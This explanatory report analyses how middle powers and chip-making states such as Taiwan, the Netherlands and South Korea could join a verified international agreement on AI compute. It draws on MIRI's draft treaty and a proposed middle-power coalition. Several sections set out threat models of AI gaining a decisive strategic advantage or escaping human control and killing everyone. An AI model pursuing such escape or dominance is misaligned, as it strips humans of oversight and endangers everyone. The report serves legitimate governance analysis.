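# How middle powers and chip-making countries could join an international agreement on AI computing power

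## What a compute agreement controls, and which countries it needs

"Compute" is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. A verified compute agreement would be an agreement between states that limits or monitors AI computing and lets members check each other's compliance. No such agreement exists, so this discussion draws on proposals for one and on evidence from the chip trade, export controls (national rules that require a licence to sell listed goods abroad) and older arms treaties. Most proposals centre on the United States and China because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. But the two countries could not run such a scheme alone. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands, most of the chips come from Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. Developers are also building large data centres in the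 Gulf, in Europe and across Asia.

Two overlapping groups of countries matter to a compute agreement. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has enough wealth, technology or infrastructure to affect AI development. A supply-chain state is a state or territory whose firms supply something advanced AI chips cannot easily be made without. South Korea belongs to both groups, while India so far belongs only to the first. Writers on the subject disagree about when these countries should join an agreement, why they would want to, and what they could ask for in return.

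### Why the proposals start from chips

Building an AI system takes algorithms, data, skilled people, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data cost almost nothing to copy and can cross borders undetected. AI chips, the processors designed for the calculations that train and run AI models, are physical goods. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts the price of one at tens of thousands of dollars and notes that demand still exceeds supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build (CNAS 2026). That delay would also prevent a government from quickly creating a secret supply of chips.

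Chips are also countable in principle, but nobody currently counts them all. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved large numbers past the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so today's records fall far short of what an agreement would require.

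### What one draft would limit

The most convenient example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty article by article. It measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers used in training. Under the draft, nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate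 the agreement has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models already exceed the main limit and anyone can download some of them.

Limits on training would have little effect if people could build large clusters in secret, so members must also declare every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists. The threshold is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the agreement's training limits. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at eight-bit precision, and a training run might realistically use half of that. Sixteen chips would therefore manage 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24, where training is prohibited. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents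 would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed the draft's ceiling. Fixed limits would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what had earlier taken 27 times as much. For this reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods and allows a technical body to change the thresholds.

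In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of the day did little to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is weaker now. They expected inspection to get harder as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since. An agreement concluded now would probably also have to monitor what finished models do, which would mean more work for countries that host data centres but don't train models of their own.

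The draft sets out how to track hardware from manufacture to destruction. Within 120 days, each member must locate its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. Monitoring of new chips begins when the processor and its memory are fabricated and continues through packaging, testing, sale and shipment, until the chip is running in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Inside the data centre, the host must accept resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors may also rerun a declared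 job to check that the result matches.

The agreement would fail if chips, or the equipment to make them, reached countries that have not joined, so the draft sets a presumption of denial on such sales. Between members, chip sales normally go ahead, but a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first means the United States and China. The rules for equipment are stricter because a chip is useful for a few years while a chip factory produces them for many, and a country might join, build an industry and leave. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere. Both numbers are guesses, but the second explains why a proposal built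 around two superpowers also needs other countries to take part.

### One chip from design to data centre

Which other countries the agreement needs most depends on what each one makes. Nvidia designs the B300, one of its recent processors, in California. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five large designers whose products make up the large majority of the world's AI compute: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All but Huawei are American, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

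To manufacture the design, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines and has stated that it never shipped one to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The mirrors inside come from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms supply silicon wafers, much of the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and the tools that apply and develop it. Chinese customs data show that the Netherlands and Japan are China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, according to *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a Nikkei Asia analysis carried by KrASIA. In 2025 China also imported $5.7 billion of equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, while direct imports from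 the United States fell to about $2 billion. American toolmakers remain important to Chinese fabs, but part of their trade now passes through Southeast Asia.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the chips in Taiwan. Epoch AI puts the company's share of advanced manufacturing at about 90%. Some sources, such as The Asset, give a share of 70% for 2025, but that figure covers all contract chipmaking, including simpler chips. Scher and colleagues believed that only two or three plants could run the production lines that made most AI chips in 2025. Inspectors would find many other products at these plants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four big American designers took only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and that the rest went into phones, personal computers and network equipment.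 Scher and colleagues consider AI chips easy to identify by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mostly from South Korea. It is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data at high speed. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of it. Only three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The same three account for more than 90% of all DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. HBM is currently the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. Epoch AI found all three suppliers effectively sold out in May 2026 and reported that the shortage should last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production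 lines, including the lithography machines. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion.

The processor and memory then go back to TSMC, which joins them on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan. This concentration makes chips easier to count. Epoch AI estimates national shares of compute largely from customs records, without inspectors. From Taiwan, the packaged chips go to factories that build them into servers, many of them elsewhere in Asia and some in Mexico. According to The Asset, Singapore accounts for 7% of the world's AI-related exports, South Korea for 6%, Malaysia for 4% and Japan for 3%.

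China also supplies the chip industry. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, and China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

A firm and its factories are often in different countries. Micron, for instance, is American but has large memory plants in Taiwan and Japan. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each of 47 countries and territories, which elements its companies supply and which are produced or operated there. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of the 137 has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. An agreement has to account for both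 where a company is based and where production takes place. Inspectors need permission from the government where the plant stands, whereas a restriction on a company's worldwide sales is easier to impose from its home country. Liu and Turobov caution that neither being a company's home country nor hosting production is enough on its own to give a government control.

### Where the chips end up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting Chinese-made chips, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, assumes that Europe has 5% of world compute, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Germany, Japan and France used to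 lead in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of AI clusters found that they played only marginal roles.

Other figures for China measure different things. China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but many of them are weak models. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the computing power of the leading chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. All of these figures are uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, and they left China out of their chart of planned sites for lack of information.

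Outside the two leaders, the largest projects are mostly recent. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments presented a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts; one gigawatt is enough for several hundred thousand of the newest chips. In the same month Nvidia, the French developer Mistral and two investors announced a 1.4-gigawatt site near Paris, and in October Google chose Visakhapatnam in India for a site of about one gigawatt. The first big plans in East Asia were smaller. SoftBank planned about 150 megawatts in a former display factory at Sakai in Japan, and SK Group and Amazon planned about 100 megawatts at Ulsan in South Korea. Malaysia's data centres are mainly in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Even a 100-megawatt site would hold tens of thousands of the newest chips and exceed the MIRI draft's declaration threshold thousands of times over.

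Plans of this size are often delayed, and the order of hosts could change within a year or two. A list of essential hosts drawn up today may therefore be out of date by the time countries sign an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranked countries as places to build data centres and found that speed matters more than any other factor. It found that a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open one year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest and Germany last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If war in the Middle East delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the Emirates would fall to fourth.

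The country that hosts AI chips often doesn't own them. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever it was located. Some countries matter because chips pass through them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Trade statistics can't prove smuggling, but they do suggest that an agreement would need customs officers in transit countries as well as inspectors in data centres.

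For the purposes of an agreement, countries fall into three groups, though these overlap. Germany makes optics and has data centres, and Malaysia both assembles and hosts chips. The table places each country according to the contribution that would be hardest to replace.

| Kind of country | Examples | What the agreement needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the inputs | Taiwan (fabrication, packaging), the Netherlands (EUV machines), Germany (optics) | Monitoring at the plants that make or package AI chips; a record of every AI chip that leaves; refusal to sell machines and key parts to non-parties |
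| Hosts the chips | United Arab Emirates, India, France, Malaysia | A register of clusters; access for inspectors, including to sites that foreign companies own; customs checks on chips in transit |
| Does both | South Korea (memory), Japan (materials and tools), and the United States and China themselves | Monitoring of factories and data centres alike; export licences; assurance that chips or memory made at home do not go to undeclared sites at home |

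## The view that the United States and China must agree first

MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty described above, makes the fullest case for starting with the United States and China. Its governance team wants a halt that lasts until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. A halt that long has to cover every country able to continue the development, but the team proposes that the two governments settle the rules first and the others join later.

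### Why these two, and why first

Scher and colleagues base the argument on their estimates that rivals would catch up in about six months if the United States halted alone, and in perhaps a couple of years if China halted too. Halting alone would therefore gain the United States too little to justify giving up its lead. A couple of years is far short of decades, but it might be long enough to bring in the rest of the world, and neither leader would have to fear that the other was pulling ahead in the meantime.

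The two countries also have the means to get others to join. According to MIRI, most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Today a government that dislikes one country's terms can turn to the other, but a pact between the two would remove that option. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly every other state would then join, some reluctantly. A group without the two leaders would have much less to offer or withhold, and it would leave out more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

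Much of this depends on the two time estimates, which Scher and colleagues took from 2025 data by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the best current systems to superintelligence. If a developer in France or the Emirates were only six months behind, other countries would have to join almost immediately, and there would be little point in negotiating with them last.

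History only partly supports having the United States and China agree first. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control has usually grown in stages, from small transparency measures to binding limits. But two parties don't necessarily agree quickly. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear forces, took nine years of intermittent talks. The draft also borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. Governments negotiated that treaty in a committee of eighteen nations.

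### A council of two

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy and the budget, and decide on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Both countries would have to consent before the Council could act. Either could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips, check what data centres run and police restricted research.

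The Council appoints the agency's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. When a delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size above which a cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Only the United States and China have the right to receive everything the agency learns, unfiltered, so that each can judge for itself whether the other is complying.

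Countries outside the Council can take part in discussions but rarely make decisions. The Council may invite selected members to its debates and show them sensitive information. Any member can raise a complaint about another, ask for a challenge inspection or suggest an amendment, but the Council can refuse the inspection and ignore the suggestion. If the two Council members agree on an amendment, it takes effect for everyone. All members attend a review conference every three years. Their influence is greatest in the agency's research division, to which each member sends a representative. The division decides which research is restricted and which is banned, although either Council member can veto its decisions.

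Only Council members pay into the regular budget, in proportions the Council sets. A small country would therefore owe no dues, but it would still have to pay for its own chip registers and domestic enforcement.

Scher and colleagues anticipate adding Council seats for states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits the Netherlands and South Korea, but they leave the choice of states to negotiation. A change to the governance structure counts as an amendment, so once the agreement is in force, either founding member could keep out a candidate, even a government that had joined in the hope of a seat. MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter account of the draft, describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two founders.

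### When other countries come in

An appendix to the draft outlines a six-stage route to the agreement. Scher and colleagues call the route hypothetical and do not recommend it as a plan, but it is the clearest account of when they expect other countries to take part.

| Stage | The United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Declare joint limits on AI use, including no first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; start tracking chips and developing ways to verify their use | Like-minded governments may share information; interested governments hold first talks |
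| 2. Regular disclosure | Open secure channels; exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems, including data-centre locations; announce major training runs in advance | Voluntarily report how many large data centres and models they have, using the two leaders' format; share in pooled AI resources |
| 3. Commitments and tests | Lead negotiations on training limits, chip monitoring and research bans; test verification methods | Make safety commitments; invest in shared research facilities |
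| 4. Agreement | Put the agreement into effect | Join, and help persuade the holdouts |
| 5. Research during the halt | Work with the other members on making superintelligence safe and on its social effects | Same work |
| 6. Safe development | Apply the solutions, with safeguards still in place | Same work |

Other countries take part from the first stage, but only voluntarily. They accept binding duties at the fourth stage, after the United States and China have led the negotiation of the main terms.

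This sequence works better for countries that host data centres than for those that make chips. The third stage includes negotiations on monitoring chip production, yet neither Taiwan nor South Korea is assured a place in them. The United States and China could agree on inspections that Taiwan or South Korea then refuses to allow. Even if neither refused, the agency could not track new chips from the factory until both governments consented. MIRI seems to recognise this, because it names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the United States and China. The chip-making countries would have to join by the time the agreement took effect, while a country with a few small data centres could join a year or two later.

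### What joining brings and what staying out costs

The main inducement in the treaty text is permission to own or make AI chips, under supervision, in the quantities that the agreement covers. Only members would have this permission. MIRI adds several offers in its commentary. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and poorer countries would get technical assistance and help with costs. Large economies would join early and build the monitoring system when it is most expensive, so much of it would already be in place for later members. The agency could also exempt safe applications, such as medical tools and self-driving vehicles, from the limits on training.

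None of the draft's fifteen articles obliges anyone to supply computing time or technical help, and MIRI doesn't say how much of either a country could expect. A country considering membership would have to weigh detailed duties against general intentions to help. Joining would not guarantee that a country could build a chip industry either, because the Council could still refuse it the equipment, and Scher and colleagues want advanced chipmaking to stay within a small group of countries.

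The penalties for staying out are more definite. MIRI proposes that, besides refusing to sell non-parties chips or chipmaking equipment, members ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries and restrict raw materials and other inputs for AI hardware. Non-parties could at first still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues note that members could stop that too and cut off access to AI models online. Economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans would follow if there were credible evidence of a forbidden project.

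As a last resort, the draft allows any member to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to try. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the member must try other measures first. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or change a regime. These rules apply to members as well as non-parties, and members promise not to retaliate against a strike that complies with them. The legal basis is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. They reply that states already use force against threats of this kind, and that written rules make the threat clearer and harder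 to abuse.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as models for dealing with governments that seek dangerous technology. North Korea is an awkward model because it left the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop it. The NPT can survive a failure like that, but according to MIRI, a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

### How countries outside could undermine the agreement

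MIRI lists the harms that countries outside the agreement could cause. The most obvious is that one of them builds superintelligence, which a government might attempt if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Members with their own chips that doubted they could stop the project might then abandon the agreement and race to build it too.

A country outside the agreement could also do harm without trying to build superintelligence. If its researchers kept improving algorithms and chips, smaller clusters would become dangerous, including some too small for members to monitor. If it built a better model than any available inside the agreement, just running that model would carry more risk. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so a handful of emigrants could greatly help a project abroad. A member state might also cheat by moving forbidden research to a country that inspectors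 cannot enter.

The other items on the list concern the incentive to join. Watching non-parties costs money, and each member's share of the work is largest at the beginning, when few members must watch many countries. Small countries would find this hardest, because the expense is large for their economies and their intelligence services are limited. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside it because they would not have to pay for compliance, so firms in undecided countries would have a reason to lobby against membership. Firms in non-party countries would lobby too, since they could keep the profits of nearly superintelligent systems without paying for a catastrophe. MIRI thinks reluctance to join could spread from country to country.

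Even so, MIRI argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the members control chip production. Non-parties could not replace their chips when they wore out or became obsolete, and monitoring would stop them from doing forbidden work on chips rented from members. Over time, the agreement would cover most of the hardware that matters.

The claim is convincing for new chips only if the agreement also includes the close allies of the United States and China. MIRI says that no outside country could produce the most advanced AI hardware if all of these countries joined. The United States and China do not control chip production without their allies, so even "partial" membership has to include most of the countries in the chip supply chain.

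Chips that non-parties already own are a bigger problem. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days, and a cluster of 10,000 could reach a hundred times that in less than four months. Waiting for the chips to wear out might not help much, because AI chips usually last several years. If researchers outside the agreement kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a country would lose ground only if its stock of chips shrank faster than that. MIRI expects much slower progress from a state with little compute. That is reasonable for a country with a few hundred chips but less so for one with a gigawatt data centre, and MIRI itself calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Partial membership therefore looks workable if the countries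 left out have few chips, but dangerous if they include a major host of AI chips.

### Duties without a vote

A middle power's obvious objection to this design is that two governments could change that country's obligations without its consent. The Council may limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, although most of the factories are in countries without a seat. It may also gain the technical means to switch off chips remotely in any member's data centres if the agency cannot verify how they are used.

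The Council's voting rule also protects its own members. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, and no clause takes away a member's vote when the suspected site is its own. The United States or China could block an inspection at home, while South Korea or the Emirates could not. A finding that a member has broken the agreement would presumably need the same consensus. The United States and China could monitor each other with their intelligence services and the agency's unfiltered information. A third country that suspected one of them would depend on the other to take up its case, and even then the suspect could veto the inspection.

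Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council can change limits faster because fewer governments have to approve each change. Speed matters because AI methods can improve suddenly, and limits that were safe one year may be too loose the next. The NPT shows the danger of requiring many governments to approve changes, since its members have adapted it through review conferences but have never amended it. An AI treaty that needed dozens of ratifications for each new threshold would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues also argue that the United States and China would have an outsized say under any rules, because no agreement can work without them.

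This is a good reason to limit the veto to a few states, but a weaker reason to limit voting to two. Under the draft, the Director-General can make the fastest changes without asking anyone first. The Council then has thirty days to confirm the change, which is enough time for a council of a dozen states to hold a majority vote. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Council on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under the NPT, but that board has 35 member states. Two vetoes can also cause delays. If Washington and Beijing fell out over Taiwan or tariffs, either could let an emergency limit lapse after thirty days, even if every other member wanted to keep it.

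A compromise would keep the two vetoes and give some other countries ordinary votes. The draft allows this because it leaves the Council's membership open to negotiation. A country whose factories are essential to the agreement could demand a seat as a condition of signing. It would have to do so before the agreement took effect, because the founders could refuse afterwards.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

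The two governments have started to talk about AI, but nothing they have agreed limits compute. Their first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the two delegations were also badly matched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign-policy officials.

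Talks resumed in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name has little to do with the superintelligence that MIRI writes about. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue". It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip export controls out of the preparatory talks. Trump said at the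 time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even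 as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

This amounts to a few early steps in MIRI's stages. The understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions resemble the joint declaration in stage one, and the incident channel resembles the secure communications in stage two. The governments have not announced any joint tracking of chips, exchange of data-centre locations or work on verification. They have also not said when other countries might take part, and Brookings lists wider participation and the link to chip controls among the unsettled questions. The November restrictions affect data centres in third countries, whose governments had no vote on them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unresolved issue is tariffs.

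## The view that middle powers should start without the superpowers

MIRI's plan cannot begin until the United States and China want it to. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Eva Behrens, Gabriel Alfour and Andrea Miotti, proposes that middle powers start without them. They would sign a treaty among themselves and then use it to press the superpowers into joining. The proposal comes from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, a non-profit that Miotti founded and runs. It builds on an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), about what a middle power can expect if nobody stops the AI race.

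### What a middle power can expect from a race

The argument starts from a prediction that AI systems will eventually do most AI research themselves. From then on, whoever has the best AI can also improve it fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this reasoning through the writings of AI executives and researchers. The reasoning ends with the leader gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to disable every rival's defences, perhaps including nuclear forces, with little loss to itself.

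A race on these terms could end in three ways, according to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. One superpower could win and dominate everyone else permanently. A superpower that saw it was about to lose could attack first and start a major war. Or humans could lose control of the AI, which might kill them all.

Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. They lack the resources to win the race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, but the paper expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten to use its weapons if a foreign AI project went too far. But AI research advances gradually, so nobody could say exactly when a project had gone too far, and a nuclear threat can't be carried out in small steps. A superpower might reasonably doubt that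 the country would follow through.

That leaves siding with one of the superpowers and hoping it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then chooses to respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If a government gave each of these four conditions a two-thirds chance, assuming the earlier ones had held, the wager would succeed about one time in five.

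Countries that side with a superpower today can do quite well. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to secure a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models. It calls the country "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates can bargain because the United States wants these assets. Amadori and his co-authors think a country with superintelligence would no longer need such partners, so the Emirati case doesn't refute their argument. But it helps explain why a government might prefer a good deal now to protection against a danger it considers remote.

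Access to a patron's technology can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic then had to disable both Fable 5 and its stronger model, Mythos, according to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). *AI geopolitics*, from the Milan business school SDA Bocconi, treats such dependence as a business risk.

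Middle powers also have a reason to act soon even if superintelligence never arrives. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that if American and Chinese companies automate large parts of other countries' economies, those countries will lose much of their diplomatic leverage.

### How the coalition would apply pressure

Amadori and colleagues suggest that the coalition take its technical rules from Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which limit training, track chips and restrict research. Those articles leave out the council of two, so members would need their own way of making decisions. The new treaty would provide ways to get reluctant countries to accept the rules.

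Under the mildest measures, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it forbids members to sell certain chemicals to non-members. The import limits could be expensive, though. Until a superpower joined, they would apply to nearly all the leading AI services, so firms in member countries would lose tools that their foreign competitors could still use.

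Members would also agree on penalties in advance, in a treaty that lists red lines for AI research and the response to crossing each one. As a country crossed more serious lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. Governments could therefore see the penalty for crossing a line before they crossed it. This partly addresses the problem with nuclear threats, because the lines are clearer and there are many steps before the harshest penalty.

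All members would impose each penalty at the same time. Amadori and colleagues expect this to spread any retaliation across the whole group, since no single country would have started the dispute. But if Washington responded with a tariff on cars, Germany, Japan and South Korea would still bear most of the cost and the Netherlands very little. The group would need a way to compensate the countries that lost the most.

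In extreme cases, members would claim a right to use force. The treaty would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so members could invoke self-defence before superintelligence existed. Scher and colleagues make a similar claim, but in their plan the United States and China help with enforcement. Under this treaty, the most likely targets would be the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

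### The 20% rule

A small coalition would face the superpowers' anger without being powerful enough to influence them. Amadori and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty would take effect only when its signatories account for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign the treaty to show others that it was willing to take part, while giving up almost nothing.

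In 2025, world GDP was about $117 trillion and world population was about 8.2 billion, so the coalition would need roughly $23 trillion of GDP and 1.65 billion people. The United States and China account for about 43% of world GDP and 21% of world population. Without them, the coalition would need about a third of the remaining GDP and a quarter of the remaining people. The table applies the rule to several possible groups, using rounded International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates and United Nations population estimates.

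| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five supply-chain states: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea | 11% | 4% | No |
| The five supply-chain states and India | 15% | 21% | No, GDP too low |
| The five supply-chain states, India, Britain and France | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| A wealthy group: the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia | 31% | 10% | No, population too low |
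| The wealthy group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The wealthy group, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines | 36% | 21% | Yes |
| No major chip supplier: India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Australia, Mexico, Indonesia | 22% | 29% | Yes |

The supply-chain states would find the test's population requirement harder to meet than its GDP requirement, because they have more than half of the GDP they need but less than a fifth of the people. Even if the whole European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia joined them, the group would have only about half the required population.

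India alone would make up the population shortfall, since it has nearly 18% of the world's people. But it has only about 3.5% of world GDP, so India and the five supply-chain states would still need partners such as Britain and France to meet the GDP requirement. If the treaty measured GDP at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices, India's share would be about 8.5%, and the six countries together would have around 18%, still slightly too little.

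Eight countries could bring the treaty into force if India were one of them. Otherwise, the wealthy group would also need several large developing countries, each of which could ask for its own concessions, so India would have a strong bargaining position. India also hosts large data-centre projects whose investors are often American.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the rule. Ten countries could meet both conditions without any of the five supply-chain states. They would have to enforce export controls on AI chips while TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers kept selling to the superpowers. GDP is a reasonable measure of how much a trade embargo would hurt, but a poor measure of control over chips. A third condition, such as a minimum share of advanced chip production, would prevent this. It would also give Taiwan, whose companies dominate that production, a near-veto over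 whether the treaty takes effect.

### Why a superpower might join

Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow once it exists, because each new member makes trade inside it more valuable and exclusion from it more damaging. Eventually, China could join and add its own trade restrictions to the coalition's, leaving the United States nearly isolated, or the United States could do the same to China. Each would have a reason to join before the other did, and the last to hold out would face sanctions from the rest of the world.

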